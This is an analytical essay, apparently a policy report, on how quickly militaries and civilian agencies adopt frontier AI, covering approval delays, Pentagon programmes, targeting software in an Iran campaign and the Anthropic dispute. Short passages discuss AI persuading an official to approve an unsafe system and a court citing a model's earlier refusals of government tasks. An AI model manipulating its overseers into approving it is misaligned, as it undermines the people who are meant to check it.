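AI saves the most time on work with documents and code. It could draft the description of the system overnight, attack a copy of the system, fix the flaws and attack it again. Since most of the paperwork isn't secret, the supplier could do much of it with a model on its own network, before the unit has any approved AI. The programme manager would still have to check that the description was true, because it might list the analysts who have access but miss the supervisor who borrows a colleague's login.

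The table assumes that the queue stays the same length even though each assessment takes less than half as long, because AI would also make applications easier to prepare and assessors would receive more of them. If AI raises an office's capacity from ten applications a month to 25, but suppliers then send in 30, the backlog grows by five every month. The guide describes similar arms races in legal services and scientific research, where each side uses AI to produce more and society gains little.

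Finally, a named official has to accept the remaining risk. Reading the file takes a few hours. Most of the two months goes to questions, second opinions and reluctance, because she will have to answer for any leak of intercepts and will get little credit if the model works well. Better evidence helps only if she believes it, and much of it will come from tests that one AI system runs on another. She may come to trust such tests after a dozen systems that passed them have run safely for a year, and more capable AI can't shorten that year.

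In this example, AI cuts the wait from 12 months to six. But if the same advances also cut D from four months to two, the frontier improves eightfold during either wait, and the unit ends up just as far behind it. Even more capable AI could save at most two more months, because the queue and the decision would still take four. If D fell to one month, the frontier would improve 16-fold in those four months.

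The government could save more time by letting the official approve a model and its successors with one signature, as long as each successor passed an agreed set of tests. This would be risky, since a successor may behave in ways that the old tests don't cover. Someone would have to accept that risk in advance, but the change wouldn't require better AI. AI that made thorough testing easier would strengthen the case for it.

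### What both camps expect

A government could go further and let an AI system accept the risk in place of the named official. In their joint statement of November 2025, both camps oppose giving current AI control over critical systems, such as government decision-making. They want every AI system treated as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not act as its makers intend. In a footnote reported by Asterisk, the *AI 2027* camp adds that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or under adequate control.

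Both camps also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Since it would learn and adapt as well as top humans, it would presumably also be very good at getting itself through an approval process. So if "far more capable" means strong AGI, the two camps hardly dispute that it could overcome most of the delays.

The dispute is over how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they don't think a company can develop it in a laboratory. The system would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. On this view, AI would need experience inside slow institutions before it could overcome them. *AI 2027* forecasts that automated research will produce strong AGI much sooner. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland signed the statement,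 their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier, if it matches top humans in most jobs well before it matches them in nearly all jobs.

Whether an AI can learn an institution's habits in a laboratory depends partly on whether people have written them down. A model could study every published procurement rule before deployment and still not know that a certain office returns every application that arrives in the last month of the financial year. It might learn this from the office's emails, if the agency let it read them, or by applying a few times. Neither would take decades, but reading the emails requires the agency's permission, and applying repeatedly takes time.

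The statement's signatories are also pessimistic about reliability. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website, and all think it possible that AI will still be unsuitable for high-assurance settings that year. Yet they also expect most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. An official could therefore have good reason not to approve a model even if it outscores every expert on those benchmarks.

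At least one of their shared expectations may have been too cautious. They thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Mathematics may not be what they meant by science, though. It is also the kind of work to which Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply least, because a proof can be checked without test subjects and without an official accepting a risk.

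### Could AI persuade the official to sign?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their original essay that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. An official who approves an unsafe system acts against her own interest, since she would take the blame for a leak. If the prediction is right, AI can help her understand the risk, but it won't be much better than a skilled colleague at persuading her to ignore it.

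They made the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially where the humans work in teams with simple software. If they are right, the intelligence unit may lose very little by using an old model for its most important job, warning about a foreign army. Those warnings are forecasts, and a model 64 times as capable by other measures might improve them only slightly.

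They argue that much of the error in such tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already near the limit. Alexander sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Someone making this argument in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but superforecasters later beat the pundits, and better ways of combining forecasts brought further gains. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought of human ability as fixed. They say that people improve with better data and tools, including AI, and that enormous amounts of computation don't improve forecasting as they do chess.

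This reply makes the prediction harder to test, because better AI may also help the humans it competes with. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that people once made the same argument about chess. Garry Kasparov maintained until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. The same could happen in forecasting. A test would have to compare AI alone with trained teams that use the same AI, on the same questions.

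The best available figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, as reported in the essay. Language models have passed the median member of the public and are about 20% behind superforecasters. At the recent rate of improvement, they would catch up by mid-2027. The essay's claim that the prediction is already failing is too strong, because the models still trail superforecasters and even a tie wouldn't refute the prediction. The projection also assumes steady progress up to the human level, but progress should slow before then if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error. If the models pass trained teams by a clear margin in 2027 or 2028, the prediction will have failed within about three years.

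The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. The essay cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. But people give up nothing when they change their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. For the same reason, they could dismiss a result showing that AI raises more money than professional fundraisers. The essay also mentions suicides and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases show that chatbots may contribute to terrible decisions by vulnerable people, but they involve no comparison with a trained human persuader.

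An experiment could come closer to the official's situation by paying real officials to review invented authorisation files and deducting money for each unsafe system they approved. Some officials would hear the case for approval from an AI and others from an experienced colleague. If those who heard it from the AI approved many more unsafe systems, L could fall in the way *AI 2027* describes, but the government would have reason to worry about why it fell.

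### The military exception

Officials may also sign sooner because their superiors order them to. Narayanan and Kapoor leave armed forces out of their account, saying that military AI has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan (2026) argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that militaries adopt AI much faster than civilians do because competition, externalised costs and secrecy weaken the usual checks. He teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point and was writing in a personal capacity.

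A hospital that already works well has little reason to risk a new tool, but a commander has to assume that the enemy may be adopting it. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

Much of the harm from failure falls on people outside the institution that buys the technology. Taxpayers pay for weapons that never work, which makes it easier to try several suppliers at once. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. On the battlefield, civilians may be harmed. Sullivan reports that AI tools let the Israeli armed forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. The law of armed conflict requires weighing expected civilian harm separately for each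 strike, so total harm can rise enormously even if every strike is lawful.

Secrecy makes mistakes hard to find. A judge may notice when a chatbot invents a legal precedent, but when a targeting system picks the wrong house, the evidence may be classified or buried in rubble, and the people who chose the system have reasons to believe that it worked. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Those were mostly human errors. AI could reduce them or repeat them faster, and outsiders would have trouble finding out which had happened.

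This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about civilian life, where Sullivan accepts that they may be right. It also supports their explanation of delay, because if an order and a frightening rival can speed up adoption, then the obstacles were in the institution and people removed them. But it counts against treating the speed limits as fixed. A government willing to accept more risk can relax some of them long before AI is capable enough to do so itself.

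How much faster armed forces become is less certain. Sullivan's evidence is mainly contracts, orders and reported uses, which come early in adoption. They don't show that units have changed their procedures or that the tools improve results, and the secrecy he describes makes both hard to check. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget, and that the United States and China are competing over whose organisational culture can adopt it. He expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, where AI operates in its native digital environment and physical logistics don't slow it down.

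Sullivan's opening example also shows how hard it can be to stop using a tool. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national-security risk because the company had limited military use of its models. Less than 24 hours later, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as they began operations in Iran. Claude had evidently become part of their work.

For the intelligence unit, the Pentagon's strategy would affect the steps that better AI does not speed up. It calls for a "wartime approach to blockers", and an official who takes two months to decide could easily be seen as a blocker. Under that pressure, she might sign off in a week. The unit would get its model almost two months earlier, but with flaws that a longer review might have found.

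## How quickly are governments and militaries adopting frontier AI now?

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has been trying to speed up decisions by officials who must approve a model before a unit can use it. It has had more success reducing the access delay than the integration delay. Access is also easier to date, because companies announce model releases and the department usually announces when its staff can log in, while nobody announces when a unit starts to work differently.

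### The 30-day rule

In a memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI Acceleration Strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. Officials must treat the ability to deploy this quickly as a primary criterion when they buy models. If capability doubles every four months, a 30-day-old model is behind the frontier by a factor of only about 1.2.

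Hegseth's rule doesn't specify how many people must have the model by day 30, so a company could arguably comply by giving it to one team. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, the strategy left it to future guidance to explain how to meet the deadline. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the one-month requirement but didn't direct any funding to the testing it calls for.

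Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The board could cancel a duplicate review of the unit's model, or a rule that makes the unit repeat a neighbouring unit's tests. It can't waive the annual budget or add assessors. According to War on the Rocks, a single security authorisation can still take 12 to 18 months, even though Congress has legislated for the armed services to reuse one another's approvals.

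Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that his office had cut the time to award some flexible contracts from years to as little as 45 days (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The statement gives only this best case, so the typical time could be much longer.

The memo also launched seven pace-setting projects. Each has a single accountable leader who reports progress monthly, and each had to hold a first demonstration with its intended users within six months, by 9 July.

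| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Have elite units and technology companies try out new ways to fight with AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Improve simulations of AI-enabled enemies |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
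| Project Grant | Intelligence | Make deterrence more dynamic and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give all three million staff access to leading models |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and deploy agents quickly and securely |

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the project with the most public results. The department unveiled it in December 2025 as a portal to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials expected Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to follow soon (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026, but Claude never did, because of the dispute described below. ChatGPT first went through months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The approval covers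 sensitive but unclassified data, so the intelligence unit still couldn't use the portal for its intercepts.

Almost nine months is close to the access delay assumed for the unit, but it is counted from the department's promise, while the access delay is counted from a model's release. The difference matters because OpenAI keeps changing the model inside ChatGPT. If the military's version had launched with a model from December, it would have been behind the frontier by a factor of about 4.5 at D = 4. If it launched with OpenAI's newest model, staff went without ChatGPT for all those months but then started with almost no lag.

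It is therefore unclear whether the department has met the 30-day rule for any named model. Checking would require the exact version, its public release date and the date military users got it. Updates to ChatGPT will be a better test of the rule than its launch was, because ChatGPT is now approved. If that approval covers later versions, OpenAI could replace the model without another long wait.

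The department had authorised only one supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks until this spring. War on the Rocks reports that it raised the number to eight on 1 May. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's technology, has called relying on a single model a mistake because any one company might fall behind. In September he told reporters that users of Maven, the military's main targeting software, had liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven had switched models months earlier. If so, some people doing classified work probably had a choice of models before GenAI.mil gave everybody else that choice.

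The number of people using GenAI.mil grew from 1.2 million in mid-May (Stanley) to 1.5 million by 20 June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is well over half the department in about seven months, though these totals can include people who logged in only once. By May the department had trained just over 30,000 people to use the portal, or about 2.5% of its users at the time.

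An anonymous official told Vincent that they can do in 20 minutes at home, using Claude, which they pay for themselves, what takes four hours on government systems. They can't connect GenAI.mil to other software, build agents with it or use it inside their inbox. This is one person's estimate, and it may overstate the benefit of a tool they chose themselves. It shows that someone can have access to a good model and still lack the connections to other software that make it useful.

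His complaint is hard to reconcile with Stanley's claim that the portal had already deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. Perhaps the tools for building agents hadn't reached his office. Or the 60,000 may be mostly chatbots with saved instructions, which can help fill in travel forms but can't do a job on their own. Another official has told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it to him, which raises usage immediately whether or not the work improves.

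### Maven in the Iran campaign

The strongest evidence that frontier AI is used routinely in combat comes from Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. Its analysts use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. During Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began at the end of February, they also used Claude through Maven to propose and rank targets. The published figures can't be compared directly because they count different things.

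| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets generated and ranked with Claude | War on the Rocks, without a named source |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes | Pentagon data, cited by War on the Rocks |
| "Upwards of 13,000" | Targets struck with help from Maven and a related data platform | Stanley |
| 5,000 in a single day | The highest rate of targeting so far | Project Maven, cited by War on the Rocks |

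The two figures of 13,000 agree less well than they seem to, because one is for strikes and the other is for targets, and forces may hit one target several times. Over the whole campaign, 13,000 strikes average about 340 a day. The department supplied most of these numbers while asking Congress to support more AI, and nobody outside it has checked them.

The figures show that Central Command used the software on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed. War on the Rocks reports that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but weapons, sensors and war plans have also changed since then. Stanley claims that Maven cut the time to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Comparing similar headquarters with and without Claude would be more informative, but commanders are unlikely to do that during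 a war.

Accuracy is a larger gap. In the most recent public test, from 2024, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. The software may have improved a great deal since then, and recognising objects is a different task from ranking targets. Still, intelligence officials have spoken of using Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that speed, most of the software's errors would go uncorrected.

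The integration delay in Central Command was longer than it appears. Claude may have been quick to integrate, but it was added to a system that already had a network, data feeds and thousands of trained users, and Project Maven had begun in 2017, almost nine years before the campaign. Maven's first engineers built software to find suspicious objects in drone footage, which analysts had been watching for up to 16 hours a day. The software worked, but analysts were still switching between eight screens and copying results into slides. Stanley concludes that "the world's best computer vision models mean nothing inside a broken workflow", which is much the same lesson factory owners had learned about electric motors. The team then sent engineers to sit with the analysts and rebuilt the software around how the analysts made decisions.

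### Missed demonstrations and empty posts

The department's record is weaker elsewhere. According to War on the Rocks, it missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects and has made no statement on their status. GenAI.mil was working by then, so the department had something to show. The memo also asks for monthly demonstrations to senior officials, so some projects may have made progress that the public can't see. But the demonstrations were supposed to prove that units could use the new systems under fairly realistic conditions, and there is no public evidence that they did.

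GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from 14 October, covers the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy so that troops will adopt them sooner. In February 2026, shortly before the Iran campaign began, the division running the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were incomplete, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports. A council that was supposed to help different parts of the Pentagon solve common problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four of those parts told GAO that more cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

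The department reported 378 uses of AI in February. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of them, including systems that recognise targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. A careful team should also find risks. The three officials' uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a company can change a model every few months and earlier tests may no longer apply.

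These vacancies slow adoption as well as weakening oversight. Someone has to tell a commander what a system can't do, and three people can't do that for 378 projects. The office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the posts while it was restructuring. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing has also shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though its staffing later recovered in part. War on the Rocks reports that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. With fewer testers, the department can put a model on its networks sooner, but users have to find its faults themselves, and they may stop using it if they find them during an operation.

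### One command and three million people

Maven had just over 50,000 users in May, fewer than 2% of the department's three million people. So Central Command could be among the fastest adopters of AI anywhere while the average unit had hardly changed.

It also had advantages that an order can't give other units. It was fighting a war, so its commanders had a reason to accept new methods and its analysts used the software all day. When the unit asked for commercial data, Stanley's office provided it within 24 hours, which no office could do for every unit at once.

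Much of the work also has to be repeated in each place. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a task force that builds tools alongside the units that will use them. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that his team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. For security officials at the football World Cup, the team cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are Hetrick's own figures, and he naturally talks about the tools that worked. Still, they suggest that a small team can shorten the integration delay for one task to months or less.

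Suppose the department had 20 such teams, each team spent a month with a unit, and 3,000 units wanted help. The teams could visit 240 units a year, so the last unit would wait more than 12 years. Tools that work in several units would shorten the queue, and Hetrick relies on trained enthusiasts to spread them between units. But the cyber agent fits the procedures of the soldiers who helped design it, and another division may keep its records differently or not have the same task.

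This is why the two delays can move in opposite directions. A new model on GenAI.mil reaches everybody on the same day, regardless of headcount, but the time needed to change how they work depends on how many units there are and how many people can help them. If access improves but the number of helpers doesn't grow, the department will accumulate capable models that most of its staff use for drafting emails.

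Some allies get access through American systems. European Command and Stanley's office built a shared digital workspace that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate training and military aid for Ukraine. It hosts the same data platform that supported the Iran campaign. An ally that joins can skip much of its own acquisition process, but its access then depends partly on decisions in Washington. The workspace is evidence that allies have access, but Stanley gives no figures for how many allied staff use it or what it has changed.

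### The dispute with Anthropic

Politics can also interrupt adoption after a model has passed every test. The memo that set the 30-day rule also told officials to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic wouldn't agree to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The company had cut its restrictions from 25 pages to these two, according to the Hindustan Times, citing the New York Times.

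The department announced its decision in February and formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. It used two separate laws, so courts could later reach opposite results. The designation lets the government stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work. Removing Claude therefore affected much more than cancelling a subscription would have, because other companies had already built it into their software.

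In mid-July the Air Force wrote to several of the largest defence contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from software in weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business. About a month later the contractors heard that they didn't have to remove the products immediately, though the litigation could change this again. Contractors that had acted at once had wasted money and were worse off than those that had done nothing. This gives contractors a reason to wait the next time they receive an urgent order, including an order to adopt a product.

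On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the designations, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send altered updates. It also cited Claude's earlier refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved.

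The point about updates could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every AI company trains and updates its own models, and the 30-day rule depends on frequent updates. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Later that month, 17 former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

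Removing Claude took about seven months. The department had planned to finish by the end of August, according to Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu*. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that all of the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But according to Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts were still using Claude through Maven in late September, including for operations related to Iran. Michael and the BBC's sources may have meant different parts of Maven, or one side may be wrong.

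In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer: "Not for sort of war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange and reports that he again called the company a risk.

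Seven months is a long time to replace a model when top leadership has ordered the change and eight suppliers have clearance. In his memo, Hegseth asks for systems whose components managers can swap at commercial speed, and Maven evidently wasn't yet such a system for all its users. Lauren Kahn, a former Defense Department official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that a model is difficult to remove once it is part of larger systems. A unit that has to switch may well get a better model, but its analysts have to learn where the new one makes mistakes, and their experience with the old one is only partly useful. A switch can therefore give a unit a newer model but add months before the unit uses it well.

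The dispute became more awkward when Anthropic produced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. In May Michael called it "a separate national security moment". In June civilian agencies wanted to use it but had no clear guidance from the White House (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Two weeks later parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, lost access to the newer Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta 2026) attributes the loss to new White House restrictions.

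Yet the NSA kept testing versions of Mythos, Anthropic's most dangerous model, as an experiment while another part of the government was telling contractors to delete the company's chatbot. According to the Hindustan Times, the NSA used these versions to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official said that stopping completely would be like "unilateral disarmament".

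The NSA's access delay was short because officials made an exception. But an agency can't easily train hundreds of people or rewrite its procedures around a tool it might lose next month. More capable AI raised the value of what the two sides were fighting over. That made exceptions more likely but didn't make a settlement easier, so it wouldn't have shortened this delay.

Sullivan's argument that rivalry speeds up military adoption fits the NSA's behaviour well but the rest of the episode less well. The department refused the supplier's conditions and so gave up a model that its own forces were using in a war.

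### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have less money and fewer secrets than militaries and aren't fighting a war, and they publish lists of what they use AI for. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025. That is 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, which implies that the number roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Some of the growth comes from clearer reporting instructions, but no one knows how much.

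Among the uses for which agencies report a stage, nearly 60% are still pilots or haven't been deployed. This is the best available evidence of a long integration delay, but it is weak, because an agency that starts many projects each year will always have many pilots, even if each takes only a few months. Measuring the delay would require following individual projects from one year's list to the next, which is difficult because some agencies don't give their projects permanent identification numbers.

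The lists may also count a chatbot for 10,000 employees and a program that three people are trying out as one use each. Many of the listed uses have nothing to do with frontier models. Five large agencies account for more than half of the total. In 2025, the average large agency reported 211 uses and the average small one reported five. As in the armed forces, a few places are far ahead, and the government-wide figure mostly reflects them.

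Brookings interviewed current and former technologists at eight agencies about what holds projects back. Several who had successfully expanded a pilot said it helped that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. Others have managers who are interested but lack the money, or the time to learn what the tools do. Staff are also scarce. The government posted 318 job advertisements asking for AI skills in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden, and only 160 for full-time roles between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The job cuts of early 2025 may have made this worse, because many AI specialists were recent recruits, who were the easiest to dismiss.

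Agencies depend heavily on contractors to deploy AI projects. Of the fully deployed projects whose origin is known, 72% involved a contractor, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. This gap could mean that agencies are getting better at building their own tools and that the newer projects will reach users later. It could also mean that agencies can build a prototype but can't turn it into a service that thousands of people rely on.

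Oversight lags here too. More than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies classify as high-impact lack some of the required information on how they limit risks. In high-impact uses, AI is the principal basis for a decision, such as one about someone's benefits. The agency may have done the tests without recording them, but a citizen who loses a benefit can't tell whether it did.

Civilian agencies can use many models over the internet, so their access delay should be shorter than the military's. Their budget process cancels part of this advantage, because planning begins about a year and a half before the financial year starts and officials have to guess what AI they will want 18 to 30 months ahead. Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches all its intended users. An agency can protect itself by budgeting for a service whose supplier keeps the model up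 to date, but it would still have to guess how its staff will use it.

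## Would a lead in AI research become a military advantage?

American companies usually lead Chinese ones in frontier models by months, while armed forces take years to adopt a model. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that openly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months, or about seven according to Epoch AI. The true gap could be smaller or larger, because China also has models it hasn't released. Either way, the speed of military adoption may decide who benefits, unless some important capabilities take little work to adopt.

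### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding developed the theory behind this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, raises productivity only as it spreads through most of the economy, which takes decades. Ding therefore argues that the country that spreads it most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. He rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and taking the profits before rivals catch up.

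In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American businesses putting computers to use more widely. Applied to armies, the theory implies that having many soldiers who can use last year's AI model is worth more than having one laboratory with this year's.

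The theory rests on a few cases of economic growth over decades, and a country could lose a war long before its productivity caught up. AI may also differ from machine tools because it can do some of the ordinary engineer's work itself, so a country short of trained people might need fewer of them. Still, the country with the best models needn't be the one that uses them most. The Cipher Brief reports that Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th for civilian AI adoption, at 28%, while Singapore is at 61%.

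Michael Horowitz, who developed the theory of adoption capacity, applies similar reasoning to AI policy in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which he and Lauren Kahn published in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. They object to the idea that one country will reach AGI first and then lock everyone else out, because researchers can't agree on what would count as AGI and no country has ever kept a general-purpose technology to itself in this way. A German invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market because of its production methods, not its engines.

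Horowitz and Kahn think China puts more weight on adoption. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use across industries by 2027, although China is also investing in AGI. Horowitz and Kahn want the US government to teach all kinds of government employees to use AI, modernise its data systems and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon.

Part of Horowitz and Kahn's essay is already dated. It described GPT-5 as a normal advance and doubted that superintelligence was imminent, but within a year AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. Their point about diffusion still holds, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. It is less clear that pursuing superintelligence would make the United States lose the adoption race. Private companies pay for most frontier research, so it doesn't take money from a budget for training analysts, and Horowitz and Kahn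 accept that some policies, such as investment in chips and power, help both goals. The goals would compete more directly if the government classified the best models for a national project, or if senior officials had time for only one of them.

Paul Scharre, who calls the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", told Rodriguez in October 2025 that American laboratories might lead by six to 12 months, but that the US military is "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adoption and perhaps ten, so the lead "means nothing". This doesn't quite follow. If both militaries take five years to adopt a model, the country with a one-year lead still fields each model a year earlier. The lead disappears only if China's military adopts models more than a year faster, and Scharre says it isn't clear which side has the advantage. He also thinks that in most military revolutions the winner was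 the army that worked out the best way to use the new weapon, even if another army had it first.

A better model also doesn't solve every problem of using AI well in combat. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. An army with a weaker model would then have the advantage if its model ran on equipment that soldiers carry.

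### A leader and a follower

Suppose the leader's companies are six months ahead of the follower's. The leader's armed forces need three years to integrate a model, and the follower's need one. Each side starts integrating every new model as soon as its own companies have it.

The leader's companies reach a certain capability in month 0, and its forces field it in month 36. The follower's companies reach the same capability in month 6, and its forces field it in month 18, 18 months before the leader's. To field it first, the leader would need a lead of more than 24 months in models or an integration delay of less than 18 months. If capability doubles every four months, the models in the follower's forces are about 23 times as capable as those in the leader's, even though the follower's companies are six months behind.

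Now suppose that automated research makes the leader's AI progress ten times as fast from month 0, which is roughly the pace that *AI 2027* describes for the summer of 2027. The follower's companies continue at the old pace. Let m be the number of months the leader's companies would have needed at the old pace to reach a given capability from their month 0 models. They now reach it in m/10 months, so the leader's forces field it in month 36 + m/10. The follower's forces field it in month 18 + m.

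| Distance from the leader's month-0 models (m) | Leader fields it, old pace | Leader fields it, tenfold pace | Follower fields it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | month 36 | month 36 | month 18 |
| 12 months | month 48 | month 37 | month 30 |
| 20 months | month 56 | month 38 | month 38 |
| 36 months | month 72 | month 40 | month 54 |
| 60 months | month 96 | month 42 | month 78 |

For three years the acceleration has no effect on the capabilities in the field, because the leader's forces are still integrating models from before it began. The follower stays ahead until month 38, but in month 42 the leader fields a capability that the follower won't have for another three years. Six months of tenfold progress are enough to produce every row of the table, even if the acceleration then stops.

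If the leader's forces can integrate only one model at a time, they do better by waiting. They could start in month 0 and have the month-0 model in service in month 36, but if they start in month 6, they get a model with five more years of progress, measured at the old pace, only six months later. An official who postponed the work would have to be confident that the acceleration was coming, because if it didn't come, the armed forces would have wasted half a year.

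The result reverses if the follower can steal the leader's models. Suppose spies copy each model six months after the leader's companies finish it. The follower still fields every model 18 months before the leader does, but those 18 months now bring as much progress as 15 years did at the old pace. In month 36, the leader's forces receive the model finished in month 0, while the follower's forces are using the one finished in month 18. Faster research therefore worsens the leader's military position until the leader protects its models or shortens its own delay in fielding them.

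### How fast is the Chinese military?

In the example, the follower takes one year to field a new capability, but nobody has published a reliable figure for China. If China needed three years, as the leader does, it would field the month-0 capability in month 42, six months after the leader. So who benefits from the American lead depends largely on the length of China's delay, which outsiders don't know.

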